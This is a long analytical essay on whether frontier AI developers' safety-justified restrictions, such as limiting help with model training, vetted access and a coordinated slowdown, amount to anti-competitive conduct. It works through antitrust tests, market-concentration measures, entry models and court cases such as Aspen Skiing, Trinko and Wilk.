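# Safety as a Justification for Restricting Competition Among AI Developers

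## When a safety measure also restricts competition

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Companies at or near this level are usually called frontier developers. They sell access to their models, and some of their customers are building AI models of their own.

Frontier developers forbid certain uses of their models, keep their strongest models for selected customers, discuss slowing down together, and ask governments for rules. They offer a safety justification for these steps, the claim that the restrictions are necessary to prevent harm from AI systems. Critics reply that the steps hold back competitors, and they are often right. But a single restriction can both reduce a danger and weaken a rival, so proving that it does one does not show whether it also does the other.

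Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, targets anti-competitive conduct, which harms the process of competition and leaves buyers with higher prices, worse products or fewer choices. It does not protect firms from losing customers to a rival with a better product.

More competition is not automatically safer, either. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that commercial pressure could set off a race to the bottom on safety, and that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter developers from cooperating even where it would plainly help. There is some sign of that pressure. In early 2026 Anthropic narrowed its promise to delay dangerous models so that it lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition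 and safety* (2024) raises the opposite worry, that apparent collaboration on safety may mask an anti-competitive alliance.

### Why the two effects arrive together

AI models now do much of the work of building AI models. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic also tests each new release by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

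This ability is a hazard because, if it grows far enough, an AI system could design and build its own successor, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. People might then lose the time or the means to test and control the result. The ability is also about the most useful thing a competitor could rent. A developer that withholds it to slow potentially dangerous work also slows work that may take away its customers, because the two are largely the same work.

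Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) warns that a company can keep its own models safe and still raise the world's risk by helping others catch up. Rivals may train a model on the outputs of the company's models (distillation), work out its methods by studying those models, or benefit from the investment that its success draws into the field. Some of those rivals may build equally powerful systems with weaker safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two later models cites this concern to explain why one of them restricts help with frontier model development. The same paragraph adds that using Claude to develop competing models already violates the company's terms of service.

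Some safety measures restrict competition more than others. A filter that blocks questions about making a pathogen barely affects rival AI developers, who do not need the answers to compete, though it may hinder biologists considerably. A filter that blocks questions about training large models directly hinders rivals, so it deserves closer scrutiny.

### Four forms of restriction

A developer acting alone can limit what customers do with a model or who can buy it. Lawyers call this unilateral conduct. Anthropic limited the use of Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, by redirecting requests for help with frontier model development to a weaker model. It limited access to Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, to a small number of vetted partners.

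Competitors can also agree to act together, which is known in law as a horizontal agreement. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI developers all endorsed a slower pace of development within a nine-hour period on 12 September 2026. Whether they agreed among themselves to do so is disputed, and *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) covers the antitrust suit over the alleged agreement.

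Finally, developers ask for public rules. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days before developers may use a markedly stronger model to help improve later ones, according to *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网).

The forms differ in how easily they can be avoided. A customer whom one developer turns away can try another. If the leading developers have all agreed on the same limit, the customer must use a weaker model. A statute binds even firms that do not exist yet. But opponents can argue against a statute in the legislature before it passes, while a company can change its terms of service in an afternoon.

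### Sincerity, error, mixed motives and pretext

Much of the public argument infers developers' motives from what they stand to gain. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that readers should doubt Amodei's motives because regulation would probably entrench Anthropic and undermine its competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports a more careful claim from Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy. After Anthropic at first hid its limit on AI research from users, Ball said the episode had made it far more respectable to dismiss AI safety as "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". His remark concerns what people will now believe and leaves open whether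 they would be right.

Companies make the reverse mistake when they answer a question about effects by describing their intentions. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei told critics Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and favour smaller ones. He also pointed out that many of the rules Anthropic has backed exempt companies below a certain revenue. The exemptions are better evidence of the rules' effects than Anthropic's stated efforts, because anyone can check which companies are exempt.

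This exchange tends to obscure several different situations. The company may believe in the danger and be right, both about the danger and about how much its restriction reduces it. Or the company may be sincere but wrong. The danger may be smaller than it thinks, or rivals may be able to get the same help elsewhere, so the restriction achieves nothing. Such a mistake is a real possibility in AI. Anthropic's own risk report acknowledges that it "isn't obvious" whether speeding up AI development raises or lowers risk overall. Faster progress leaves less time to study and regulate dangerous systems. But it may also preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states, and it may bring advanced AI into a world with less spare computing hardware, where a sudden leap would be harder.

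In other cases the motives are mixed. Safety staff and sales staff may want the same restriction for different reasons, or one executive may have both reasons and be unable to say which matters more. This is probably usual for a company that sells a technology it considers dangerous. One fair test is whether the company would have adopted the same restriction, equally broad, if it had no rival to hurt. The remaining case is pretext, which is narrower than critics often suppose. A stated safety reason is a pretext only if it did not drive the company's conduct, and it can be a pretext even when the danger is real.

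A safety measure adopted in good faith can still raise prices for customers. In a hypothetical case, Larch sells a coding model for $100 a month, and three smaller firms use it to write the software that trains their own competing models. Larch's safety staff discover that the model sometimes introduces faults into training software that ordinary tests miss, and they persuade management to block that use. Nobody mentions the rivals. The smaller firms now have to write the software by hand, which adds $20 to their cost for each subscription they sell. The market price rises to $112, so every customer pays $12 more. The block costs Larch $2 per subscription, so Larch earns $10 more on each one than before.

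Suppose instead that the idea came from the sales director, who wrote in an email that the block would finish the other three firms. The email is damning, and a court would want to see it, but the software would still have the faults. If a judge lifted the block because of the email, three firms would go back to training models on code that may be unsound. The judge needs to know how often the faults occur and whether a warning, or a tool that scans for them, would have protected the smaller firms as well as the block did, and the email isn't evidence of either.

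### Bootleggers, Baptists and the costs of rivals

Long before AI, economists noticed that safety rules can also restrict competition. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle describes joining a federal body in 1976 to review proposed regulations, expecting to teach regulators some economics. To his surprise, industry representatives did not always oppose the costly rules, and a few feared that he and his colleagues would succeed in removing them. He concluded that industry often wants regulation because it protects firms from competition and new technology.

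Yandle's example is the law that closes bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for it on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support it too because it closes their legal competitors for the day. Regulators are content because the law is easy to administer. Yandle thought such alliances work best where there is a broad public concern whose "solution" moves money from one group to another, in this case from bartenders to bootleggers. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, he later called the theory crude and noted that others had used it to explain things as different as antitrust and the North American trade agreement.

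The theory does not discredit the Baptists, though people often cite it for that purpose. Who sells drink on Sunday has no bearing on whether drink ruins families. The theory is more useful as a guide to the details of a rule, where the two groups want different things. A Baptist would like the police to chase the bootleggers as well. Similarly, someone who fears fast AI progress above all should want a limit to bind the leading developer too. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pressed this point against Anthropic in a thread that Willison (2026) reproduced, arguing that a lab that has the best model and wants a slowdown should bar itself from using that model for frontier work.

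AI fits the story badly in one respect. Yandle's two groups are separate people, but among AI developers the same people may fill both roles. In July 2026, for example, more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers, including Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to slow AI development. Critics immediately raised the concern of regulatory capture, in which public rules are shaped to serve the firms they regulate. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) found merit in the criticism. Because the signatories all worked for frontier developers, their employment doesn't show which of them were motivated by safety and which by profit.

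Yandle explains why a firm might welcome a burden, and *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), by the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman, shows when the burden is profitable. In their account, a firm that cuts its prices below cost to hurt a competitor loses money at once, usually faster than its smaller victim, in the hope of charging higher prices later. A firm that raises its rivals' costs can profit immediately, because the rivals produce less and prices rise, even if none of them goes bankrupt. Salop and Scheffman note that a compulsory product standard may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

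Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small ones. The dominant firm's profit is (*p* − *AC*) × *x*, where *p* is the price, *AC* its average cost and *x* the quantity it sells. If *x* stays fixed, the strategy pays whenever the price rises by more than the firm's average cost does, as in Larch's case, where the price rose by $12 and its average cost by $2. The size of the price rise depends on the buyers. The price rises by the full $20 added to the rivals' costs if buyers would buy the same amount at any price, but it can't rise at all, and the strategy earns nothing, if they would stop buying at the smallest increase.

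A firm can raise its rivals' costs by restricting their supplies. *Exclusion and Antitrust* gives the example of Alcoa, the American aluminium company, which allegedly signed contracts in 1914 that paid electric utilities not to supply rival producers. Alcoa bought no electricity under these contracts. A model that writes training software is a similar input, but the law may treat a developer that limits its own model differently from a firm that pays others to withhold their products.

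Wesley Liebeler did not accept the broader programme. Replying to a later version of the argument, he stressed that US courts had come to require proof of injury to competition in the market, not just to a competitor. Salop and Scheffman's conditions partly answer this objection, because for antitrust purposes they look for a loss to consumers as well as profit to the dominant firm and injury to its competitors. They also allow that consumers may benefit despite a higher price if the same step makes the product worth more to them, as a real gain in safety might. But their model includes only buyers and sellers. If a restriction prevents a catastrophe, most of the people it saves will not be customers, and the benefit will not appear in the price or the quantity sold. The safety justification therefore has to be examined separately.

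### The questions in order

It is easier to judge a safety measure that also restricts competition after establishing exactly which uses the firm restricted, for which customers, and whether it exempted itself. Firms tend to understate the scope of a restriction in their press releases, and angry users tend to overstate it.

The next question is whether the developers behind the restriction have market power, the ability to raise prices, lower quality or set terms without losing enough customers to make the move unprofitable. If customers can easily switch to an equally good model, the restriction does little harm to competition, and the judge may never have to decide how dangerous AI research is. Market share alone does not settle whether a restriction harms competition. *Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1987) shows that raising rivals' costs does not always require market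 power in the classical sense.

The safety reason needs to be tested only after that. For it to hold, the danger has to be real, the restriction has to reduce it, and there must be no less restrictive alternative, meaning another measure that would address the danger with less harm to competition. Larch's block might fail this last condition even though everything its safety staff said was true.

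A developer that claims safety justifies a restriction knows more about its models than any outsider, but it also has the most to gain if the claim is accepted. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reports that few people trust the industry or the safety advocates who come from inside it. Outside review can give a better basis than trust for judging the claim. The independent evaluator METR, with access to some unpublished material, examined Anthropic's argument that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion. A reviewer with similar access could test the opposite claim, that a danger is high enough to justify a restriction.

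The right response depends on what was wrong with the restriction. If the danger is real but the filter is too broad, the remedy is a narrower filter. If the safety reason was a pretext but customers can quickly switch to another provider, there may be little for a competition authority to do.

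## Measuring market power among frontier AI developers

Competition authorities judge whether a firm has market power using a method they developed largely for mergers. They define the market, calculate each firm's share, and assess how easily new firms could enter and buyers could switch. This method fits AI imperfectly because, as *AI and the Economy* (2026) notes, AI can lower barriers to entry and create economies of scale at the same time. An analyst can therefore easily find evidence for or against market power.

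### Which products compete

US agencies define markets with the hypothetical monopolist test, which the Department of Justice's *Market Definition* sets out. The analyst picks a group of products and asks whether a profit-seeking firm that was their only present and future seller would impose a small but significant and lasting price increase, usually about 5%, on at least one of them. Prices outside the group are assumed not to change. If the increase would be profitable, the group is a market. If it would drive away too many customers, the analyst adds the products those customers would switch to and repeats the test.

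Suppose four developers sell closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's own service or its partners. They have 1,000 customers between them, each paying $100 a month and costing $40 to serve, so together they earn $60,000 a month before fixed costs. If an imaginary monopolist owned all four and raised the price to $105, it would earn $65 per customer, and the increase would be profitable if no more than 76 customers left. Customers who moved from one of the four to another wouldn't count as leaving. Those who moved to something else would, such as an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. If 50 customers would leave, closed models are a market of their own. If 120 would, earnings would fall to $57,200, and the open-weight models belong in the market too.

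The break-even loss of customers is *t*/(*t* + *m*), where *t* is the price rise and *m* the margin, both as fractions of the original price. Here, with a 5% price rise and a 60% margin, it is 0.05/0.65, or 7.7%. With a 20% margin, it would be 20%. A high margin affects the analysis in two opposing ways. Each lost customer costs the firm more profit, which suggests a wide market, but a firm that sustains a high margin presumably has customers who don't leave easily, which suggests a narrow one. An expert witness can therefore argue for either conclusion by stressing only one of these effects.

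The result of the test also depends on the starting price. If the four developers already charge as much as customers will pay, a further rise will push people towards poor substitutes, and the test will wrongly count those as competitors. Economists call this the cellophane fallacy, after a 1956 case in which the US Supreme Court cleared the chemicals company du Pont because cellophane seemed to compete with other wrapping materials. The current price is a sensible starting point in a merger case, because the agencies want to know whether the merger will make things worse. But in a dispute over a restriction that has been in force for a year, the restriction may already have raised the current price.

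The hypothetical monopolist test covers other terms of sale as well as price, which suits an industry that competes through free versions and usage limits. Refusing to help with model training worsens the terms for a group of customers whom the developer can single out by their requests, and US agencies may define a market around such a group. If a developer limits help with AI research, the relevant market could then be models good enough to assist with that research, which is much narrower than the market for chatbots. A model several months behind the best might satisfy a law firm that wants contracts summarised but be nearly useless to a company trying to catch up with the leading developers.

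The current US merger guidelines let the agencies define markets without the hypothetical monopolist test, for instance from direct evidence that firms compete. Shapiro (2024), in *Evolution of the Merger Guidelines*, warned that giving the test a smaller role may weaken the government's merger cases. His warning probably applies to AI, where data on customers switching between products are scarce and a judge may be tempted to settle for a plausible description of the industry.

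### Shares and the concentration index

Once the market is defined, an analyst can calculate how concentrated it is. US agencies generally use the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* defines as the sum of the squares of the market shares. A market with only one firm has an HHI of 10,000. Squaring gives large firms more weight, so a firm with a 40% share adds 1,600 points while a firm with 5% adds 25.

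If four hypothetical frontier developers have market shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10%, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If customers regard open-weight models as good substitutes, the market also includes the suppliers of those models. If the four developers hold 60% of this wider market and eight open-weight suppliers hold 5% each, the developers' shares fall to 24, 18, 12 and 6%. These shares contribute 1,080 points and the open-weight suppliers add 200, so the index falls to 1,280.

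Under the guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. The agencies presume a merger unlawful if it adds more than 100 points and leaves the index above 1,800, or if it adds more than 100 points and creates a firm with over 30% of the market. The merging firms can try to rebut the presumption. If the second and fourth of the invented developers wanted to merge, the two market definitions would lead to opposite results:

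| | Four frontier developers only | With eight open-weight suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Largest share before the merger | 40% | 24% |
| HHI before | 3,000 | 1,280 |
| Points added by the merger | 600 | 216 |
| HHI after | 3,600 | 1,496 |
| Merged firm's share | 40% | 24% |
| Presumed unlawful | Yes | No |

The companies, products and customers are the same in both columns. If the open-weight suppliers split the remainder equally, the four developers together would need about 76% of the wider market for it to count as highly concentrated.

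The thresholds are a policy choice. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), the 2010 guidelines set the threshold at 2,500 and required an increase of more than 200 points. The 2023 guidelines returned to the numbers the agencies had used from 1982 until 2010, and The Global Legal Post reports that the second Trump administration kept them.

Actual market shares are hard to obtain. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on access to language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Those three shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 2,770, and the remaining 12% could add at most 144 points. By either set of thresholds, that is a highly concentrated market, if business spending on language models counts as a market. Among consumers, however, far more people used ChatGPT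 than Claude. Spending can also understate the use of open-weight models, because a company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines may pay the developer nothing.

Even a good index measures only concentration. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI supply chains, draws on earlier work by Shapiro to argue that concentration may rise because efficient firms win customers. The guidelines' presumption also applies to mergers, not to limits on what customers may do with a model. For unilateral conduct, the US test is monopoly power, which courts seldom find in a firm with less than half the market. A leader with 40% could therefore do real damage to a small rival and still fall outside the US law of monopolisation. A firm may also lawfully gain monopoly power with a better product. As Marar (2024) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and Antitrust Law*, the offence is exclusionary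 conduct that builds or protects that power.

### Why the market may hold only a few firms

Developers must spend a great deal to train a frontier model before earning any revenue from it. A simple model of entry shows why this upfront cost may leave room for only a few developers. The model assumes Cournot competition, in which each firm chooses how much to produce while taking the other firms' output as given.

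Let the price be *P* = *a* − *bQ*, where *Q* is total output, *a* is the price at which nobody would buy, and *b* is how much each extra unit lowers the price. Each firm pays *c* per unit produced and a fixed cost *F* to be in business. A firm that sells *q* units gains *P* − *c* from selling one more, but loses *bq* because the price of its other units falls. It stops expanding when this gain equals the loss. With *n* identical firms, *Q* = *nq*, and solving gives *q* = (*a* − *c*)/(*b*(*n* + 1)). The price then exceeds the unit cost by (*a* − *c*)/(*n* + 1), and each firm earns (*a* − *c*)²/(*b*(*n* + 1)²) before its fixed cost.

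Firms keep entering until those earnings only just cover *F*. The number that fits is therefore

*n* = (*a* − *c*)/√(*bF*) − 1.

With *a* − *c* = 120 and *b* = 1, the market can support five firms if the fixed cost is 400, and they charge 20 more than the unit cost. If the fixed cost is 1,600, the market can support only two firms, and they charge 40 more than the unit cost. Both markups can arise without any wrongdoing by the firms.

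Ben Cottier and colleagues, in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024), estimated that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016. If demand were constant, growth at that rate would reduce the five-firm market to two firms after one year and one firm after two. But the number of firms also depends on demand for AI, which has not been constant. If the number of buyers grows as fast as the fixed cost, the market can support as many firms as before.

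The first few competitors lower prices the most. In this example, the markup over unit cost is 60 with one firm, 40 with two and 30 with three, but going from ten firms to twenty-five lowers it only from about 11 to about 5. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) uses a similar benchmark and places specialised chips, cloud infrastructure and access to frontier models much closer to a concentrated oligopoly than to perfect competition. A restriction that reduces the number of frontier developers from three to two would therefore cost buyers far more than one that reduces it from eleven to ten.

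In the model, firms sell identical products and compete on quantity. If two such firms competed on price instead, they would undercut each other until the price reached the unit cost, and neither would recover its training costs. Real developers avoid this partly because their products differ and partly because they run short of computing capacity. The model also omits investors who will fund years of losses, entrants that save on training by building on open-weight models, research speed-ups that compound a lead, and compliance costs, which add to *F*.

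The most serious omission may be that developers choose how much to spend on training. John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) studies industries in which firms compete by spending on quality or advertising. When such a market grows, winning it becomes more valuable, so the leaders spend more and the number of firms need not rise. If AI works this way, rising demand will not help small developers survive, because it is one reason training costs rise.

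### Natural monopoly

A market is a natural monopoly when one firm can supply everything buyers want at a lower total cost than two or more could. The entry model describes such a market because each additional firm pays the fixed cost again. With *F* = 1,600, two firms spend 3,200 on fixed costs, while one firm would spend 1,600. Buyers are still better off with two firms than with an unregulated monopolist. Their surplus, the most they would have paid minus what they did pay, is 3,200 with two firms and 1,800 with one. But if a regulator held a single firm to the lowest price that covered all its costs, the surplus would be about 5,480.

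That is the economic case for regulating a natural monopoly instead of breaking it up. It assumes that the regulator knows the firm's costs and that the firm will keep improving its product without a rival. Both assumptions look very optimistic for AI.

In *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022), the law professor Tejas Narechania concluded that some AI applications may be natural monopolies because of the fixed cost of developing them and the way developers optimise them. He thought public oversight would usually work better than market discipline in those cases. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek focused on foundation models, the large general-purpose models used in products like ChatGPT. They expected the most capable of these to tend towards natural monopoly and the models behind the frontier to face intense competition.

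Their later article, *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), describes fierce competition among the leading developers and places the danger mainly in the future, when economies of scale and scope may tip the market towards one firm. The two findings are compatible, since firms may compete hardest when they expect only one or two of them to survive. In the 2023 paper, Vipra and Korinek also wanted authorities to keep the market contestable, so that a challenger could still displace the leader. On that view, a rule against using a model to build competing models deserves attention even while several developers are competing for customers, because it can affect who challenges them next.

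### Entry, switching and changes of leader

In early 2024, Marar saw little sign that new firms were shut out of the market. He wrote that larger models favoured wealthy developers, but that smaller firms could challenge the incumbents without their own data centres by renting computing power from cloud companies and starting from open models. This argument fits firms that adapt models or build products on them better than firms that train frontier models, which still have to pay for the training run even if they rent the computing power.

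Open-weight models are the most direct check on what closed developers can charge. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. That delay is slight for most office work, so a closed developer that raised its prices sharply would risk losing customers who use its models for such work. Open-weight models give much less protection to a company at the edge of AI research, particularly if the pace of improvement is rising. The check also depends on firms continuing to give away models that are expensive to build, and they could stop.

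Evidence on switching is mixed. In a mid-2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, only 11% of companies had changed their model provider in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from their existing provider. This may mean that switching is difficult, or that customers were content. The 11% figure also misses companies that use several models and can shift work to a cheaper supplier without changing provider. A better measure would be how each supplier's volume changed after a price rise, an outage or a new restriction.

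The market leader has changed. By the venture firm's estimates, OpenAI's share of business spending fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40%. OpenAI's lead in 2023 did not let it keep its customers regardless of what it did. Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, sees this as normal for digital markets. He argues that leaders in these markets often lose their position suddenly, and that regulators are wrong to assume the markets settle into permanent monopoly. Nokia, BlackBerry and Palm all looked strong before Apple released the iPhone in 2007 and Android phones followed a year later.

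Barnett's history is a good reason not to project this year's shares ten years ahead. It is weaker evidence that power disperses, because the lead in a product can change hands while the group of companies that could plausibly take it stays small. Apple took the phone market with Google close behind, and Google's free office programs cut into Microsoft's share. Barnett also cites a survey in which the proportion of American teenagers using Facebook fell from 71% in 2014–2015 to 32% in 2022. In the same survey, Instagram, which belongs to the same company, rose from 52% to 62%.

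In September 2025, federal judge Amit Mehta gave weight to the prospect of entry when he declined to break up Google, which he had earlier found to have a monopoly in online search. According to Bloomberg Law's *Google Saved From Breakup in Antitrust Case by AI Threat* (2025), he thought AI chatbots were not yet close to replacing Google search but "may yet prove to be game changers". The ruling shows that a credible entrant can influence a remedy before it has taken much of the market. But Google also develops frontier AI, so the technology that threatens its search business also gives it a way into the new market.

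### Falling prices and operating losses

Developers can also point to falling prices, which few people would associate with a monopoly. Epoch AI found in March 2025 that the price of reaching a given level of performance had been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the task.

But falling costs lower prices even without competition. In the entry model, a monopolist passes on half of any fall in unit cost, and five firms pass on five sixths. An analyst therefore needs to compare the fall in price with the fall in the cost of running the models, which developers rarely publish. Epoch's measure also holds quality fixed, so it shows that last year's performance became cheap, which does not help a buyer who needs this year's best model to stay in business.

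Losses don't rule out market power either, because a developer with high fixed costs can charge well above its unit cost and still lose money. CNBC reported in 2024 that OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion that year on revenue of $3.7 billion, but that alone doesn't show that OpenAI lacked market power. The five firms in the entry model each charge 20 more than their unit cost and make no profit after paying for training. A developer might take in $100 million, spend $40 million serving those customers and spend $80 million training its next model. It would report a loss of $20 million despite a 60% margin on its sales.

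A developer's margin on existing customers is a better measure of its market power than its overall profit, but a high margin does not prove market power, since it may be the only way to pay for training. Some losses are an investment in future market power, if the developer expects to raise prices after its competitors run out of money. Salop and Scheffman distinguish cutting one's own prices from raising rivals' costs, and a developer that is already losing money has good reason to prefer raising rivals' costs if that is less expensive.

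### Cloud and chip suppliers

A developer's market power also depends on its suppliers. *Artificial Intelligence* treats an AI system's capability as an output made from inputs, and argues that the structure of the supply chain determines where market power can exist. A developer with strong rivals may still depend on a cloud company that has few, and the cloud company will then get much of the profit and some of the control.

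Critics worry that large technology companies will use their investments in AI developers to extend their dominance from cloud computing into AI. Barnett thinks the deals are mostly an efficient division of labour. The technology companies supply money and computing infrastructure, and the developers supply expertise in building models. Developers typically deal with several of these companies, so no single company can easily shut out the others. He also believes the arrangements make it easier for independent developers to enter the market. His argument is strongest where contracts are non-exclusive.

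The best-known partnership began with Microsoft holding an exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models through its cloud. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to end it in April 2026. In exchange, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue from reselling the products. The change allowed OpenAI to pursue deals with rival clouds such as Amazon's. Barnett's supporters can say that the market loosened the tie without a court order, while critics can say that it lasted through the years in which the market took shape.

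ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft over a restriction on where OpenAI could buy computing power. Their complaint in *Bryant et al v. Microsoft Corporation* alleges that Microsoft, which also competes with OpenAI, used an exclusivity clause to limit OpenAI's supply of computing power, which kept ChatGPT's output low and its price high. The complaint also alleges that during a price war in February 2025, ChatGPT cost 100 to 200 times as much per token, the small unit of text developers use to measure usage, as competing services.

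If that figure is right, it is hard to reconcile with the simplest account of the market. Customers who stay with a product at a hundred times the price of another either do not see the two as close substitutes or pay in a way that hides the difference, as subscribers on a flat monthly fee may well do. A high price also would not prove that OpenAI had market power, because on the subscribers' own theory, OpenAI was harmed by a supplier that rationed it.

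At a hearing in April 2026, Microsoft called the subscribers' injury indirect and speculative (Miller, 2026, *Microsoft wants ChatGPT subscribers' US claims sent to arbitration or dismissed*). Judge P. Casey Pitts later dismissed the antitrust claim but refused to send the case to arbitration (Law360, *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*). At this early stage, a judge decides whether the complaint supports the claim, before any trial of the evidence, so the order leaves open whether the exclusive supply deal raised prices. It does suggest how difficult it is for an AI developer's customers to hold the developer's supplier responsible for what they pay.

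In December 2025 a federal judge dismissed claims against Amazon by Subspace, a defunct technology firm, because Subspace had not adequately alleged a "dangerous probability" that Amazon would achieve monopoly power in cloud computing. Amazon's position as one of a few large suppliers was not enough to show that probability. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Defeats Rival Over Cloud-Computing Monopolization Claims* (2025) reports that Subspace was free to amend its complaint.

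Krishnamurthy, in *Musk-OpenAI Trial Previews How Antitrust Will Steer AI’s Future*, hopes for a variety of competing ways to finance AI and notes that economists have long thought "divided technical leadership" can produce useful innovation. But for a customer whom a developer has turned away, the number of alternatives matters less than their spare capacity. Three other developers may have equally good models and want the business, but the customer cannot switch if none of them can get enough chips to serve another large customer this year.

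## Testing a safety justification step by step

A customer refused by a developer does not automatically have a legal claim against it, even if no other supplier is available. Much depends on whether the developer acted alone or under an agreement with its competitors.

### Acting alone and acting together

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US antitrust statute of 1890, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Section 2 prohibits monopolising a market or attempting to, which a firm can do alone. The Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union has similar rules. Article 101 covers agreements, and Article 102 covers abuse by a dominant firm, meaning one strong enough to act largely without regard to its competitors and customers. American developers with customers in Europe must obey both articles, and fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover (Hua and Belfield,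 *AI & Antitrust*, 2021).

A firm without market power is mostly free to refuse to deal with others, because they can go elsewhere. Even a monopolist usually has this freedom. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004) concerned Verizon, the established local telephone company in New York, which had a statutory duty to share its network with competitors. A customer of one competitor alleged that Verizon filled competitors' orders late, or not at all, to keep people from switching. The Court held that this was not monopolisation. It reasoned that forced sharing might discourage both sides from investing and would require judges to set prices and terms, which they do badly. Regulators had also already penalised Verizon, so an antitrust suit would have added little. That last reason carries less weight in AI, where few developers face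 a regulator with similar powers over access to their models.

The main exception is *Aspen Skiing* (1985). One company owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen, Colorado, and for years it had sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. After repeatedly demanding a larger share of the proceeds, it cancelled the ticket and then refused to sell its competitor lift tickets even at the full retail price. Giving up these presumably profitable sales suggested that it expected to earn more later by weakening the competitor. Verizon, by contrast, had never shared its network voluntarily, and the services in dispute were not on sale to the public. In *Trinko*, the U.S. Supreme Court placed *Aspen Skiing* "at or near the outer boundary" of liability under section 2. Creighton and Jacobson (2012) point out that *Trinko* also restated the traditional right to refuse to deal but left out the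 old qualification that the firm must not be trying to create or maintain a monopoly.

AI developers fall somewhere between the two cases. They sell their models to the public, as the Aspen company sold lift tickets, so refusing to sell to one kind of customer at the ordinary price looks more like *Aspen Skiing*. But a developer that has always barred a use has no earlier practice to abandon.

Courts give agreements between developers much less latitude than a single developer's own decisions. Some types of agreement, such as price-fixing, are per se illegal, meaning that courts condemn them without hearing any justification. Courts might treat an agreed pause in AI development this way. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing a restraint's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. A US court will probably not intervene if one developer's terms of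 service bar customers from AI research, but the same term may be illegal if three developers agree to adopt it.

### Five questions

No court has laid down a single test for AI safety measures, but decisions on both sides of the Atlantic support five questions.

| Step | Question | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Harm | Does the restriction harm competition, and not merely a competitor? | Higher prices, lost choices, rivals' added costs |
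| 2. Kind of reason | Is the danger something other than competition itself? | A named risk: who gets hurt, how, and through which use |
| 3. Real reason | Did that danger drive the decision? | Timing, internal documents, equal application to the firm itself, disclosure |
| 4. Alternatives | Would a milder measure be adequate? | Fit between restriction and risk, trials of other measures, outside review |
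| 5. Balance | Is the benefit worth the harm? | Estimates of both, with their uncertainty |

If a restriction harms competition, the safety justification has to survive steps 2, 3 and 4 before anyone weighs it.

### Step 1: Harm to competition

In 1966 the American Medical Association (AMA) labelled chiropractic an unscientific cult. Under the association's code of ethics, that label barred doctors from referring patients to chiropractors, accepting patients from them or teaching them. Four chiropractors sued, and the resulting federal appeals decision, the Seventh Circuit's *Wilk v. American Medical Association* (1990), bears on almost every step of the test.

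The court treated market power as the threshold question and noted that AMA members received about half of all fees paid to US health care providers. But it accepted direct proof of harm in place of a detailed market study. Patients had lost a free choice of treatment, and chiropractors had to buy their own X-ray machines because hospital radiologists would not work with them, a plain case of raising rivals' costs. When the market's boundaries are in dispute, someone judging an AI restriction can likewise rely on direct evidence that buyers paid more or lost a product they wanted.

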